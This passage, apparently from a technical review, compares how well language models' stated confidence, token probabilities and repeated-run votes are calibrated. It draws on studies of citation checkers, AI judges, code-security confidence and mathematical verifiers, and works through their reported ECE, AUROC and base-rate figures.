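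The best results came from using the model only where the checker was unsure. The checker decided 882 of the 1,119 test entries itself and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which could run further searches. Together they flagged 99.0% of the fabricated entries and 3.7% of the valid ones, if entries that neither could resolve are counted as flagged. If 2% of entries were fabricated, about 35% of these flags would be right, compared with 10.4% for Sonnet alone. The researchers regard this as an upper bound, because they designed the checker and the benchmark together.

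*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) also keeps a separate category for doubtful cases. Its program scores how closely a reference matches a database record, and labels it "Existing" at 0.85 or above, "Fabricated" below 0.60 and "Unresolved" in between. The scores measure similarity, not probability, but the paper also reports that 97% of "Existing" labels and 88% of "Fabricated" labels were correct. The 88% applies to references that language models wrote, so a journal would need to correct it for the base rate of fabricated references in its own submissions.

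## Stated probabilities and token probabilities compared

The citation checkers in the previous section stated their confidence as a number, and some wrote 0.95 whether they were right or wrong. A developer can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for a number, either from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes or from how often its verdict changes across repeated runs. These methods often give very different numbers for the same output. The studies comparing them cover verdicts, answers to questions and whole programs, not individual flags.

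### What each method measures

The wording of the request affects what a stated probability refers to. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tried asking AI judges both "how confident you are about your answer" and "how likely your answer is to be correct". Only the second is clearly a request for the probability of an event.

Token probabilities come in two main forms. The first, often called P(True), is the probability of "True" or "Yes" after a question about whether a claim is true. The second form uses the probability of the verdict itself. If a judge has to choose between answers A and B and assigns probabilities $P_A$ and $P_B$ to the two letters, its confidence is

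$$\frac{\max(P_A, P_B)}{P_A + P_B},$$

which can never be lower than 0.5. Both forms measure how likely the model is to write a certain word next. That matches the probability that the claim is true only if training has brought the two into line.

A third method runs the model several times with some randomness and counts the verdicts. If eight runs out of ten choose A, the confidence in A is 0.8. As with repeated audits by bug finders, this estimates the chance that another run would agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) distinguishes this from the chance that the answer is correct.

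The last method scores the whole text that the model generated. Let $p_t$ be the probability the model gave to the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of a text with $T$ tokens. The product of all the $p_t$ is the probability of writing exactly this text. It shrinks as texts get longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean instead:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}.$$

Suppose a program has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. Its score is 0.99. If the token that selects the function for storing passwords instead had a probability of only 0.2, the score would fall to 0.982. That choice decides whether the program is secure, but it hardly affects the score because the other 199 tokens are routine and outweigh it.

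### From token probabilities to stated ones

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and found that large models' token probabilities could be well calibrated, especially in base models, which have learned only to predict text. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made GPT-4's token probabilities less well calibrated.

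The same year, Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues proposed a way around the problem in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They found that the probabilities assistant models wrote out were better calibrated than the models' probabilities of giving each answer, which they estimated by sampling. Later comparisons had different results. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, cite a 2024 study in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and another in which agreement between sampled answers did better than stated confidence.

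Post-training also damages calibration in more recent models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the base and assistant versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and read confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points, but they also raised ECE by 15.8 points, of which the chat format accounted for only 2.7.

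The paper cites two possible causes. The reward models used in post-training may give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Training a model on people's preferences may also concentrate its probability on one answer, leaving less for others that could be right.

### AI judges choosing between two answers

An AI judge can compare two answers without identifying a specific flaw in either. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared ways of getting a judge's confidence on 490 pairs of chatbot answers. In one, the judge replied with only "A" or "B", and Landesberg read the token probabilities of the two letters. In another, the judge stated the probability that A was better. The table compares both probabilities with how often A was better according to the reference labels.

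| Range of probabilities | Stated: average | Stated: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average error across the five bins was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages weight every bin equally, so they are not ECEs, which weight each bin by the number of pairs it holds. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where their errors were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by bin size would probably raise their average error.

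The stated probabilities also did more to separate the pairs in which A was better from the rest. The share of pairs in which A was better rose by 64 percentage points from the lowest bin of stated probabilities to the highest, but by only 30 for token probabilities. Pulling the token probabilities towards 50% would reduce their calibration error but wouldn't close that gap. However, when the judge stated about a 69% chance that A was better, A was better less than half the time.

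Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. (A different Tian led *Just Ask for Calibration*.) They asked each judge for a confidence from 0 to 100, counted its votes over ten runs, and read the token probabilities of the two options where they could. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability for six of the eight judges with all three measures. The table gives examples.

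| Judge | Correct choices | ECE, stated | ECE, ten votes | ECE, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

(The accuracies come from the runs with stated confidence.)

For GPT-4.1, stated confidence may do better only because its numbers are lower. The judge was right about 63% of the time under all three methods. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 0.90 when stated and 0.98 by votes or token probabilities. This difference does not show that stated confidence was better at picking out the mistakes, and the paper does not report AUROC, which would measure that. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.29 for stated confidence and 0.35 for token probability.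 Giving every verdict a 63% chance of being right would have scored 0.23, which is better than both.

Mistral-Nemo, one of the weakest judges, scored only 20%, although random guessing would pick the right answer half the time. The paper does not explain this. The scoring may have required more than a single correct choice, such as the same verdict with the answers in both orders. If so, the confidence and the score would refer to different events, and some of the apparent overconfidence would come from that mismatch. Token confidence can't fall below 0.5 in this setup, so Mistral-Nemo, which scored 23% in the token runs, must have an ECE of at least 0.27 in those runs.

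### Does early commitment explain the overconfidence?

According to Landesberg, the token probabilities are poor because they show how confident the model is after it has committed to an answer format, whereas asking for a probability makes the model deliberate. Landesberg didn't test this explanation, and other results count against it.

Stated and token probabilities are hard to compare partly because they are measured at different points. When a judge replies with a single letter, the token probability is measured as the model chooses, before any text commits it to either option. In Tian and colleagues' prompt, the judge states its confidence after giving its verdict. The stated confidence is usually lower than the token probability, even though it follows a commitment.

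A model that has to answer with a letter can still put 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, so the format doesn't force the probabilities to extremes either. The base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested also had to choose a letter, but had ECEs of only 0.04 to 0.10. The assistant versions of the same models, in the chat format, had ECEs of 0.11 to 0.42. Post-training explains that difference better than the answer format does.

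Kim and Kang provide the most direct evidence about context. They took answers from five small open models to questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset combinations. They then measured each answer's token probability, changing only the text before the answer and keeping its stated confidence and correctness label fixed. In one condition the preceding text was the bare question, and in another it was the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

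With the bare question, token probabilities averaged 0.15 and had an AUROC of 0.57, little better than chance. With the original prompt, under which the model had produced its answer, they averaged 0.73 and were overconfident in all 20 combinations, but their AUROC rose to 0.76, above the 0.70 for stated confidence. Commitment to the answer could explain the higher probabilities, but it can't explain a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, because that separation improved.

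Most of the change came from the instructions. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply had little effect, but adding an instruction to give only a short guess was enough to remove stated confidence's AUROC advantage, even though that instruction didn't mention confidence. Two studies can therefore disagree about which method is better because their prompts differ.

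The commitment explanation is most plausible for models that reason at length before answering, which Kim and Kang did not test. Let $x$ be the question and $r$ the reasoning that the model writes before its verdict. The overall probability of verdict A is

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, r).$$

If the reasoning ends with "so A is better", the probability of A as the next verdict, $P(A \mid x, r)$, will be close to 1. Suppose 60% of the possible lines of reasoning lead to A and the rest to B. The token probability of the verdict in any single run will still be close to 1, but voting over many runs will give A about 60% of the votes.

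The results from JudgeBench only partly fit this account. Voting had a lower ECE than stated confidence for five of the 14 judges. Three of the five were DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its reasoning, as expected if their reasoning varied between runs. Voting also made these three more accurate, which alone would reduce overconfidence. But DeepSeek-R1's token probabilities were as well calibrated as its votes, and reasoning had not pushed them all to near 1. They averaged about 0.85 if the model was overconfident throughout. Voting had about twice the ECE of stated confidence for Claude Sonnet 4. Its ten votes were almost always unanimous, although more than a third of its verdicts were wrong.

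Evidence is also mixed on whether deliberation improves confidence. In another of Landesberg's experiments, telling a judge to think step by step before scoring answers reduced its accuracy from 39% to 35%. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had two OpenAI models reason before stating a probability, but the choice of number was still nearly fixed. The number's first token had an entropy below 1 bit, less than that of a coin toss. A stated probability can therefore be subject to early commitment too.

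Asking for several estimates spreads the numbers out more. In all 15 of Jhang's main tests, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. The questions had no known true probabilities, so this doesn't show that the new numbers were better calibrated.

### Confidence that generated code is secure

For program security, token probabilities looked even worse, but the comparison was between different kinds of measures. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) had three models write programs for 100 Python tasks that tend to produce security flaws. Each model wrote 12,000 programs, 20 per task at each of six temperatures (settings that control randomness). A program counted as secure if it passed the task's functional tests and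 no test attack succeeded. About 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs, 17% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's and 6% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's were secure.

The four methods gave quite different results for GPT-4o-mini. The overconfidence gap is the average confidence minus the share of programs that were secure. The last column gives the share of all programs that were insecure but received a confidence of at least 0.8.

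| Method | ECE | Overconfidence gap | Insecure with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a probability after writing the code | 0.46 to 0.48 | 0.46 to 0.48 | 33% to 35% |
| Token probability | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 84% to 85% |
| Share of the 20 programs that pass the tests | 0.00 | 0.00 | Under 1% |
| List possible flaws, then state a probability | 0.55 at temperature 0, under 0.10 at the highest | 0.55 to 0.03 | 42% to 1% |

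The token measure appears to measure the code's fluency rather than its security. Siddiq and colleagues describe it as an aggregate of token probabilities that approximates the likelihood of the generated text, but give no exact formula. It doesn't involve asking the model about security. A dangerous way of building a database query can be very predictable because many programs in the training data use it.

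At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini's token confidence averaged about 0.95, and almost every insecure program scored at least 0.8. The ECE of 0.80 is good evidence that code generated with high token confidence can still be insecure. The study did not test whether token probabilities would fail if a developer asked "Is this code secure?" and read the probability of "Yes".

The third method runs the security tests on all 20 programs for a task and gives each program the share that passed. If 3 of the 20 are secure, every program gets 0.15, and 15% of them are secure. Its near-perfect calibration is guaranteed because the score comes from the test results it is supposed to predict. That makes it unusable as a confidence score, since anyone who had run the tests would already know which three programs were secure. Ordinary voting instead counts the model's own verdicts, which doesn't require knowing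 the right answer.

Listing possible flaws first gave the best usable results for GPT-4o-mini, but only at high temperatures. At temperature 0, it was worse for all three models than asking for a number, and Gemini's ECE was 0.70 instead of about 0.25. The method needs several generations per program, so disagreement between them at high temperatures may lower the confidence.

Part of the overconfidence in the stated probabilities arises because the scoring didn't match the question. The prompt asked for the probability that the code was secure assuming it passed the functional tests, but the researchers counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. About 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs passed the tests, and 14% of all its programs were secure, so 39% of the passing programs were secure. A model that answered the question perfectly would have given an average of 39% and looked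 overconfident by 25 percentage points. When Siddiq and colleagues looked only at programs that passed the tests, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.25 to 0.15 for Gemini and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Qwen, but considerable overconfidence remained.

The figures for insecure code with high confidence are also easy to misread. The paper's discussion takes GPT-4o-mini's 33% to mean that a third of its high-confidence programs were insecure, but the 33% is a share of all programs. Let $f$ be the share of all programs that were insecure with high confidence, and $s$ the share that were secure. Even if every secure program had high confidence, the insecure share of the high-confidence programs would be

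$$\frac{f}{f+s}.$$

Given averages of 33.9% for $f$ and 14% for $s$, at least 71% of GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence programs were insecure, compared with at least 51% for Gemini and at least 86% for Qwen. A developer who trusted stated confidences of 0.8 or more would have accepted mostly insecure code from all three models.

Some of the paper's figures disagree with each other. For Qwen's stated confidence in security, one table gives an ECE of about 0.41 and another about 0.25, and the rate of insecure code with high confidence is 38% in one and 9% in the other. The lower figures come from a comparison between confidence that the code is secure and confidence that it works. In that comparison, all three models were more overconfident that their code would work than that it was secure. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that a model can detect many security flaws from the text of a program but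 can't detect a missing library or an unusual test environment.

Stated confidence was much less well calibrated on repairs to real projects. The models had to patch known vulnerabilities in 125 tasks across four programming languages, and each model's average ECE rose to about 0.7. Of all GPT-4o-mini's patches, 83% were insecure and had a confidence of at least 0.8, and these made up nearly all of its insecure patches. Most of the increase in GPT-4o-mini's ECE came from patches that prevented the project from building. Gemini's ECE was still 0.52 among patches that did build, about twice its level on the self-contained tasks.

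### Confidence in a model's own output

In the security study, each model assessed code it had written, while a critic often reviews someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this matters by putting the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. The researchers supplied every answer themselves, including the wrong ones, so answer quality was the same in both versions.

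All six open models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. On MMLU, the average increase was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". ECE rose by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. GPT-5.2's confidence also rose, by 8, 11 and 22 points.

The models' confidence was inflated. Each question had four options and exactly one was right, so a model's confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the options came from the user and from 198% to 315% when they appeared to be the model's own.

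The paper's proposed remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's text when asking for confidence. It needs no retraining and works with any chat model. For a critic, this would mean copying each flag into a new request instead of asking the critic in the same conversation how sure it is. Anthropic's review plugin already gives each finding to a fresh agent for scoring. None of these studies tested the effect on flags, so the size of the benefit for a code reviewer is unknown.

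Changing who seems to have written the text may not remove all of the bias. Kim and Kang showed models answers without saying where they came from. On questions a model had originally got wrong, its confidence in its own wrong answer was 4 percentage points higher than in another model's wrong answer, and about the same as in the correct answer. The model may have held the same mistaken belief both times, which a fresh request would not correct.

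The same experiment shows that stated confidence can be of little help in judging answers from another source, which is a verifier's usual task. On average, models gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of the pairs and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. Wording sometimes affected confidence more than correctness did. On one set of trivia questions, models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than an equally correct alternative name.

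### When each method does better

In some comparisons, token probabilities are clearly better calibrated than stated ones. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models about every answer option in turn, P(True) had a lower ECE than stated percentages for all six models, in both their base and assistant versions. Three-quarters of the options were wrong, as many candidate flaws might be, and the stated percentages for these were far too high. P(True) was still not good enough to rely on, since for five of the six assistant models in the chat format its Brier score was worse than the 0.19 from giving every option a 25% chance.

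Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the two methods more evenly matched when Qwen3-32B sorted texts into categories. Stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE and a higher AUROC than token probability. Token probability did slightly better on a measure of how accuracy improves as the least confident verdicts are discarded. Random numbers had an ECE of 0.22, lower than either method, but could not separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

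The following table shows how much the result depends on the task and on what the researchers measured.

| Comparison | ECE, stated | ECE, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts (Merdjanovska and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Short answers, token probability after the bare question (Kim and Kang) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Short answers, token probability after the original prompt (Kim and Kang) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
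| Judging each exam option, average of six chat models (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.29 | Not reported | Not reported |

Stated confidence did less well in the test of discarding doubtful verdicts because it took so few values. On a set of film reviews, Qwen gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. A user who wanted 98% accuracy had to discard 39.7% of the verdicts, because the next lower cutoff discarded 23.6% and reached only 97.9%.

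The two methods can be combined to get round this. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to the other digits it could have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to calculate an average:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit}=d).$$

Suppose the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit was 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Weighting each digit by its probability gives a combined confidence of $87 + 4 = 91$. On the film reviews, this method produced 630 different values instead of eight, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding only 28.1% of the verdicts. It takes no more computation than asking for a number. The ranking is finer, but ECE stayed at about 0.23, so the overconfidence remains.

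The formula is only approximate because it treats the two digits as independent, and it needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. A developer who sees only the text has to choose between stated confidence and repeated runs. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, counting verdicts over four runs cost four times as much as a single verdict and separated right from wrong less well than one stated confidence score. Averaging the stated confidence over four runs did better, but cost nearly seven times as much.

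When a critic's developer can read token probabilities, the results suggest asking the model directly whether each claimed flaw is real, reading the probability of "Yes" or "True", and comparing it with the model's stated confidence on the same flags. The probability score for a whole generated text is a poor measure of confidence because it mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. Repeated runs are most useful where the model's reasoning varies. They add little where the votes are nearly unanimous even when wrong, as with Claude Sonnet 4 on JudgeBench.

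With either method, a developer must choose the cutoff using the prompt in which the critic will run. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing only the text before an answer moved the average token probability from 0.15 to 0.73. A cutoff of 0.5 chosen under one prompt could therefore accept nearly all flags under another, or almost none. Their results also suggest that a cutoff tuned on a model's own answers will not suit answers from another source, which tend to get lower token probabilities. A team should therefore test its critic on that critic's own flags, raised on the kind of code it will review.

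## Verifiers of mathematics: too much confidence that flawed work is sound

The citation checkers and code reviewers in earlier sections often raised false alarms. Verifiers of mathematics often make the opposite mistake and give flawed work high confidence scores. Suppose a verifier gives each of 100 solutions a 90% chance of being correct, but only 60 are. A reader who trusted the scores would expect 10 flawed solutions, when there are actually 40.

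Most of the evidence concerns verdicts on a step, an attempt or a whole proof, and only one of the studies below tests individual flags. Two studies measure calibration, both for estimates of how likely an attempt is to reach the right answer. The others test whether the verifier ranks, accepts or grades work correctly.

### From a classifier's score to the probability of "Yes"

Verifiers are usually language models trained as classifiers. The classifier reads a problem and a proposed solution and returns a score between 0 and 1, and is trained to score correct solutions near 1 and incorrect ones near 0. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that gave 0.999 to an incorrect solution. In the problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 and to a bundle of two other services, which normally cost $10 each, at a 20% discount.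 The solution overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34.

Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the simplest version, the model answers immediately. In the other, it first writes out a check of the solution. A single written check can contain mistakes of its own, so they sampled 32 and averaged the results:

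$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the solution and $v_i$ is the $i$-th written check. Tim's solution now scored 0.0015. The result was less clear for a second solution, which contained an algebra slip. Its score fell from 0.827 with the classifier to 0.438 with written checks, which is only just a rejection.

These are selected examples, and the main experiments tested how well the verifier ranks solutions, not whether its scores are calibrated. The verifier chose the best of several solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, which raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. As with CriticGPT's reward score, scores that rank solutions well aren't necessarily probabilities.

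Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, which is another reason for caution. Even if a score of 0.8 were calibrated on this mixture, the base-rate correction used for citations would reduce it to 17% when the solver (the model that writes the solutions) is right only 5% of the time.

### A correct step and a successful attempt

A process reward model scores a solution after each step instead of only at the end. Its scores can help a program abandon a bad line of reasoning early or choose which of several partial solutions to continue. Developers train these models on step labels, which may come from people, AI judges, or sampling many ways to finish the solution and counting how many succeed.

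These sources of labels measure either whether a step is correct or whether an attempt that continues from it will eventually reach the right answer. Suppose a solver has written three correct lines of a solution to a hard problem and still needs an idea that it finds only 20% of the time. The score should be 1 if it judges the work so far, but 0.2 if it forecasts success. Conversely, a wrong step could have a 0.7 chance of leading to the right answer if the solver usually notices and repairs the mistake.

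A low forecast of success therefore doesn't show that a line is flawed. A critic that treated a 20% chance of success as an 80% chance of a flaw would flag all three correct lines. The forecast also depends on who finishes the work, which has no bearing on whether a line is correct.

### How far the scores overestimate success

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested how well process reward models' scores forecast success. For each problem, a solver wrote eight solutions. The researchers cut each solution off after every step and had the same solver finish it eight times from each point. They estimated the chance of success as the share of continuations that reached the right answer, so six out of eight gave 0.75, and compared this estimate with the process reward model's score.

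This procedure takes a lot of compute. With 500 problems and ten steps per solution, it requires 320,000 continuations. The estimates are also rough, with a standard error of up to 0.18, because each uses only eight continuations.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that had scored highest among small open models on an earlier benchmark. Six solvers attempted MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table shows each solver's success rate on a single attempt and the verifier's ECE before and after the correction described below.

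| Solver | MATH500 solved | ECE, before and after | AIME solved | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28, 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24, 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24, 0.15 | 3% | 0.28, 0.08 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13, 0.09 | 8% | 0.48, 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16, 0.14 | 9% | 0.40, 0.09 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11, 0.09 | 14% | 0.51, 0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10, 0.09 | 9% | 0.35, 0.10 |

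Nearly all of the error on AIME was overestimation. For R1-Qwen-7B, the root-mean-square difference between the score and the estimated chance of success was 64 percentage points. ECE was much higher on AIME than on MATH500 for four of the six solvers and slightly higher for Llama-3.1-8B. It was lower only for the weakest solver, Llama-3.2-1B.

Park and colleagues say that overestimation is worse for weaker solvers. This is true on MATH500, where the two Llama models have the highest errors, but on AIME the order is almost reversed, and the strongest solver has the highest error. Llama-3.2-1B hardly ever succeeds on AIME, so its ECE of 0.24 is roughly the average score the verifier gave its work. If the verifier overestimated at every level, it must have given R1-Qwen-7B's work an average score above 0.5. The reversal may occur because a very weak solver makes obvious mistakes, which the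 verifier marks down, while a better solver's failed attempts look more convincing.

The AIME results also show why a success forecast makes a poor flaw detector. A perfectly calibrated forecast for Llama-3.2-1B would be close to zero from the first line, even when that line was correct. A program that reported a flaw wherever the forecast fell below 0.5 would therefore flag almost everything the model wrote.

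### A correction that predicts a range

Park and colleagues corrected the scores by retraining a small part of the process reward model on solutions to 500 other problems from the same source as MATH500. The new version predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the chance of success instead of a single score. The true chance should fall below the 10% quantile in one case out of ten, so it serves as a cautious estimate.

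The technique is called quantile regression. Let $p$ be the success rate estimated from the continuations, $r$ the model's prediction and $\beta$ the quantile it should predict. The training penalty is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\,p-r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\,r-p).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a prediction that is 0.2 too high costs 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low costs only 0.02. This imbalance pushes the prediction down. The expected penalty is lowest when

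$$(1-\beta)\Pr(p<r) = \beta\,\Pr(p>r),$$

which means that $\Pr(p<r) = \beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the two kinds of error cost the same, and the model predicts the median. The "after" figures in the table use this median prediction.

The correction reduced ECE for every solver on both sets of problems, although its training data included no AIME problems. The improvement on MATH500 was small for the two Qwen-2.5 solvers. The improvement on AIME was large for every solver, but a verifier can get much of it by giving low scores to everything. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a constant score of 0.004 would also have been well calibrated for it.

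High scores on AIME remained unreliable after the correction. Park and colleagues also computed a calibration error that weights every confidence bin equally, so a few high scores count as much as many low ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, this error fell only from 0.46 to 0.40, while ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.08. The correction least improved the high scores, which someone would use to find the few promising attempts.

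Simpler corrections, which adjust every score by the same fitted formula, did worse, especially on AIME. If an easy algebra problem and a hard geometry problem both have a score of 0.8, the formula gives them the same corrected score. The retrained model reads the problem and the partial solution, so it can lower one score more than the other.

### Deciding how many attempts to make

Park and colleagues used the corrected forecast to decide how many times a solver should attempt a problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. To make this at least $C$, a program needs

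$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

A 99% chance of at least one success requires seven attempts when $p$ is 0.5 and 44 when $p$ is 0.1. If the verifier's estimate of $p$ is 0.5 but the true value is 0.1, the program stops after seven attempts and has only a 52% chance of having found a correct solution.

The experiment set the number of attempts per problem, up to 64, before the first attempt, using the verifier's score for the question alone. With the uncorrected verifier, the program averaged 1.04 attempts on MATH500. The formula allows a single attempt only when the score $p$ is at least 0.99, so the verifier must have given at least 96% of the questions a score that high. On AIME, at least three-quarters of the questions got such a score, though the best solver succeeded only 14% of the time.

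Whether this is extreme overconfidence depends on what the score means. A bare question contains no mistakes, so a score near 1 is reasonable if it means that nothing has gone wrong yet. It is far too high if it is meant as a forecast of success. An uncorrected score also can't reflect who will attempt the problem, because the verifier is given only the question.

Correcting the scores made the method useful on MATH500. With the cautious 10% quantile, R1-Qwen-7B solved 85.7% of the problems using 31% of the attempts, compared with 86.4% when it always made all 64 attempts. Llama-3.2-1B solved 46.2% using 64% of the attempts, compared with 47.6% when it made all of them. With the uncorrected scores, Llama-3.2-1B had solved only 22.8%.

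On AIME the corrected program used between 91% and 100% of the allowed attempts, so it saved little. R1-Qwen-7B used 96% of the attempts, but its accuracy was 18% instead of 27%. The 27% is 16 of 60 problems, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The formula also assumes that the verifier can pick out a correct solution whenever one exists. If it can, the highest success rate that a 99% target and the 10% quantile can guarantee is $0.99 \times 0.9$, or about 89%. That guarantee holds only if new problems resemble the ones used for the correction, and AIME problems don't.

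### Verifier error and solver mismatch

An overestimate of success can have two causes. The verifier may misjudge the work, or its training may have reflected a better solver than the one now using it. In October 2026, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separated them. Let $r$ be the verifier's score, $q_{\text{train}}$ the chance of success for the solver that produced its training labels and $q_{\text{new}}$ the chance for the current solver. Then

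$$r - q_{\text{new}} = (r - q_{\text{train}}) + (q_{\text{train}} - q_{\text{new}}).$$

Suppose the verifier's score is 0.8, the original solver would succeed 70% of the time, and the new one 30%. Of the total error of 50 percentage points, 10 come from the verifier and 40 from the change of solver. A verifier that was exactly right about the original solver would still overestimate the new solver's chances by 40 points.

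To isolate the verifier's own error, Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on problems that combine text and images, leaving out one collection of geometry problems. The verifier's errors varied but centred on zero for new problems from a collection used in training, and were substantially larger for the geometry problems. The success rates for both sets came from the data used to build the verifier's labels, so a change of solver could not explain the difference.

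They then measured success rates with a weaker solver. The scores were now too high on average even for familiar problems, and the overestimation was greater on MathVision, an unfamiliar set. Because this second comparison measures the total error, the greater overestimation on MathVision could come from the verifier, the weaker solver, or both.

Their correction, BayesianPRM, addresses the two causes in turn. The verifier produces several scores for each step, and a second network learns which of them to trust for that kind of step. The method then shifts weight towards the lower scores. If $w_m$ is the weight on score $r_m$ and $\beta_2$ controls the strength of the shift, the new weight is proportional to

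$$w_m\,e^{-r_m/\beta_2}.$$

For example, two equally trusted scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would average 0.7. With $\beta_2 = 0.2$, the lower score gets 88% of the weight, and the result is 0.55.

Across four benchmarks, average ECE fell from 0.257 with a standard process reward model to 0.186. On MathVision it fell from 0.321 to 0.210. An ECE of 0.186 is still too high to read the scores as probabilities. The part of the Brier score due to overestimates fell from 0.195 to 0.148, but the deliberate pessimism also raised the part due to underestimates from about 0.015 to 0.026. This is a net improvement when overestimation dominates, but it could make a verifier worse if it were already too pessimistic about a strong solver.

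### Flawed proofs that pass

A proof has no final answer to check against an answer key, so a verifier has to judge the argument itself. The remaining studies measure how often verifiers do this correctly but don't test whether any stated confidence matches the result.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, November 2025) reports a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 proofs written by a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B. The proofs addressed two hard problems from the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and every one contained a critical error. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, so its accuracy was 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%), but any confidence above zero that those seven proofs were sound would have been miscalibrated.

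As with citations, the base rate matters. If only 2% of a large batch of proofs were sound, and the verifier accepted all of these and 14.6% of the flawed ones, only about 12% of the accepted proofs would be sound. The 14.6% is uncertain. Even if the 48 judgements were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from 7% to 27%.

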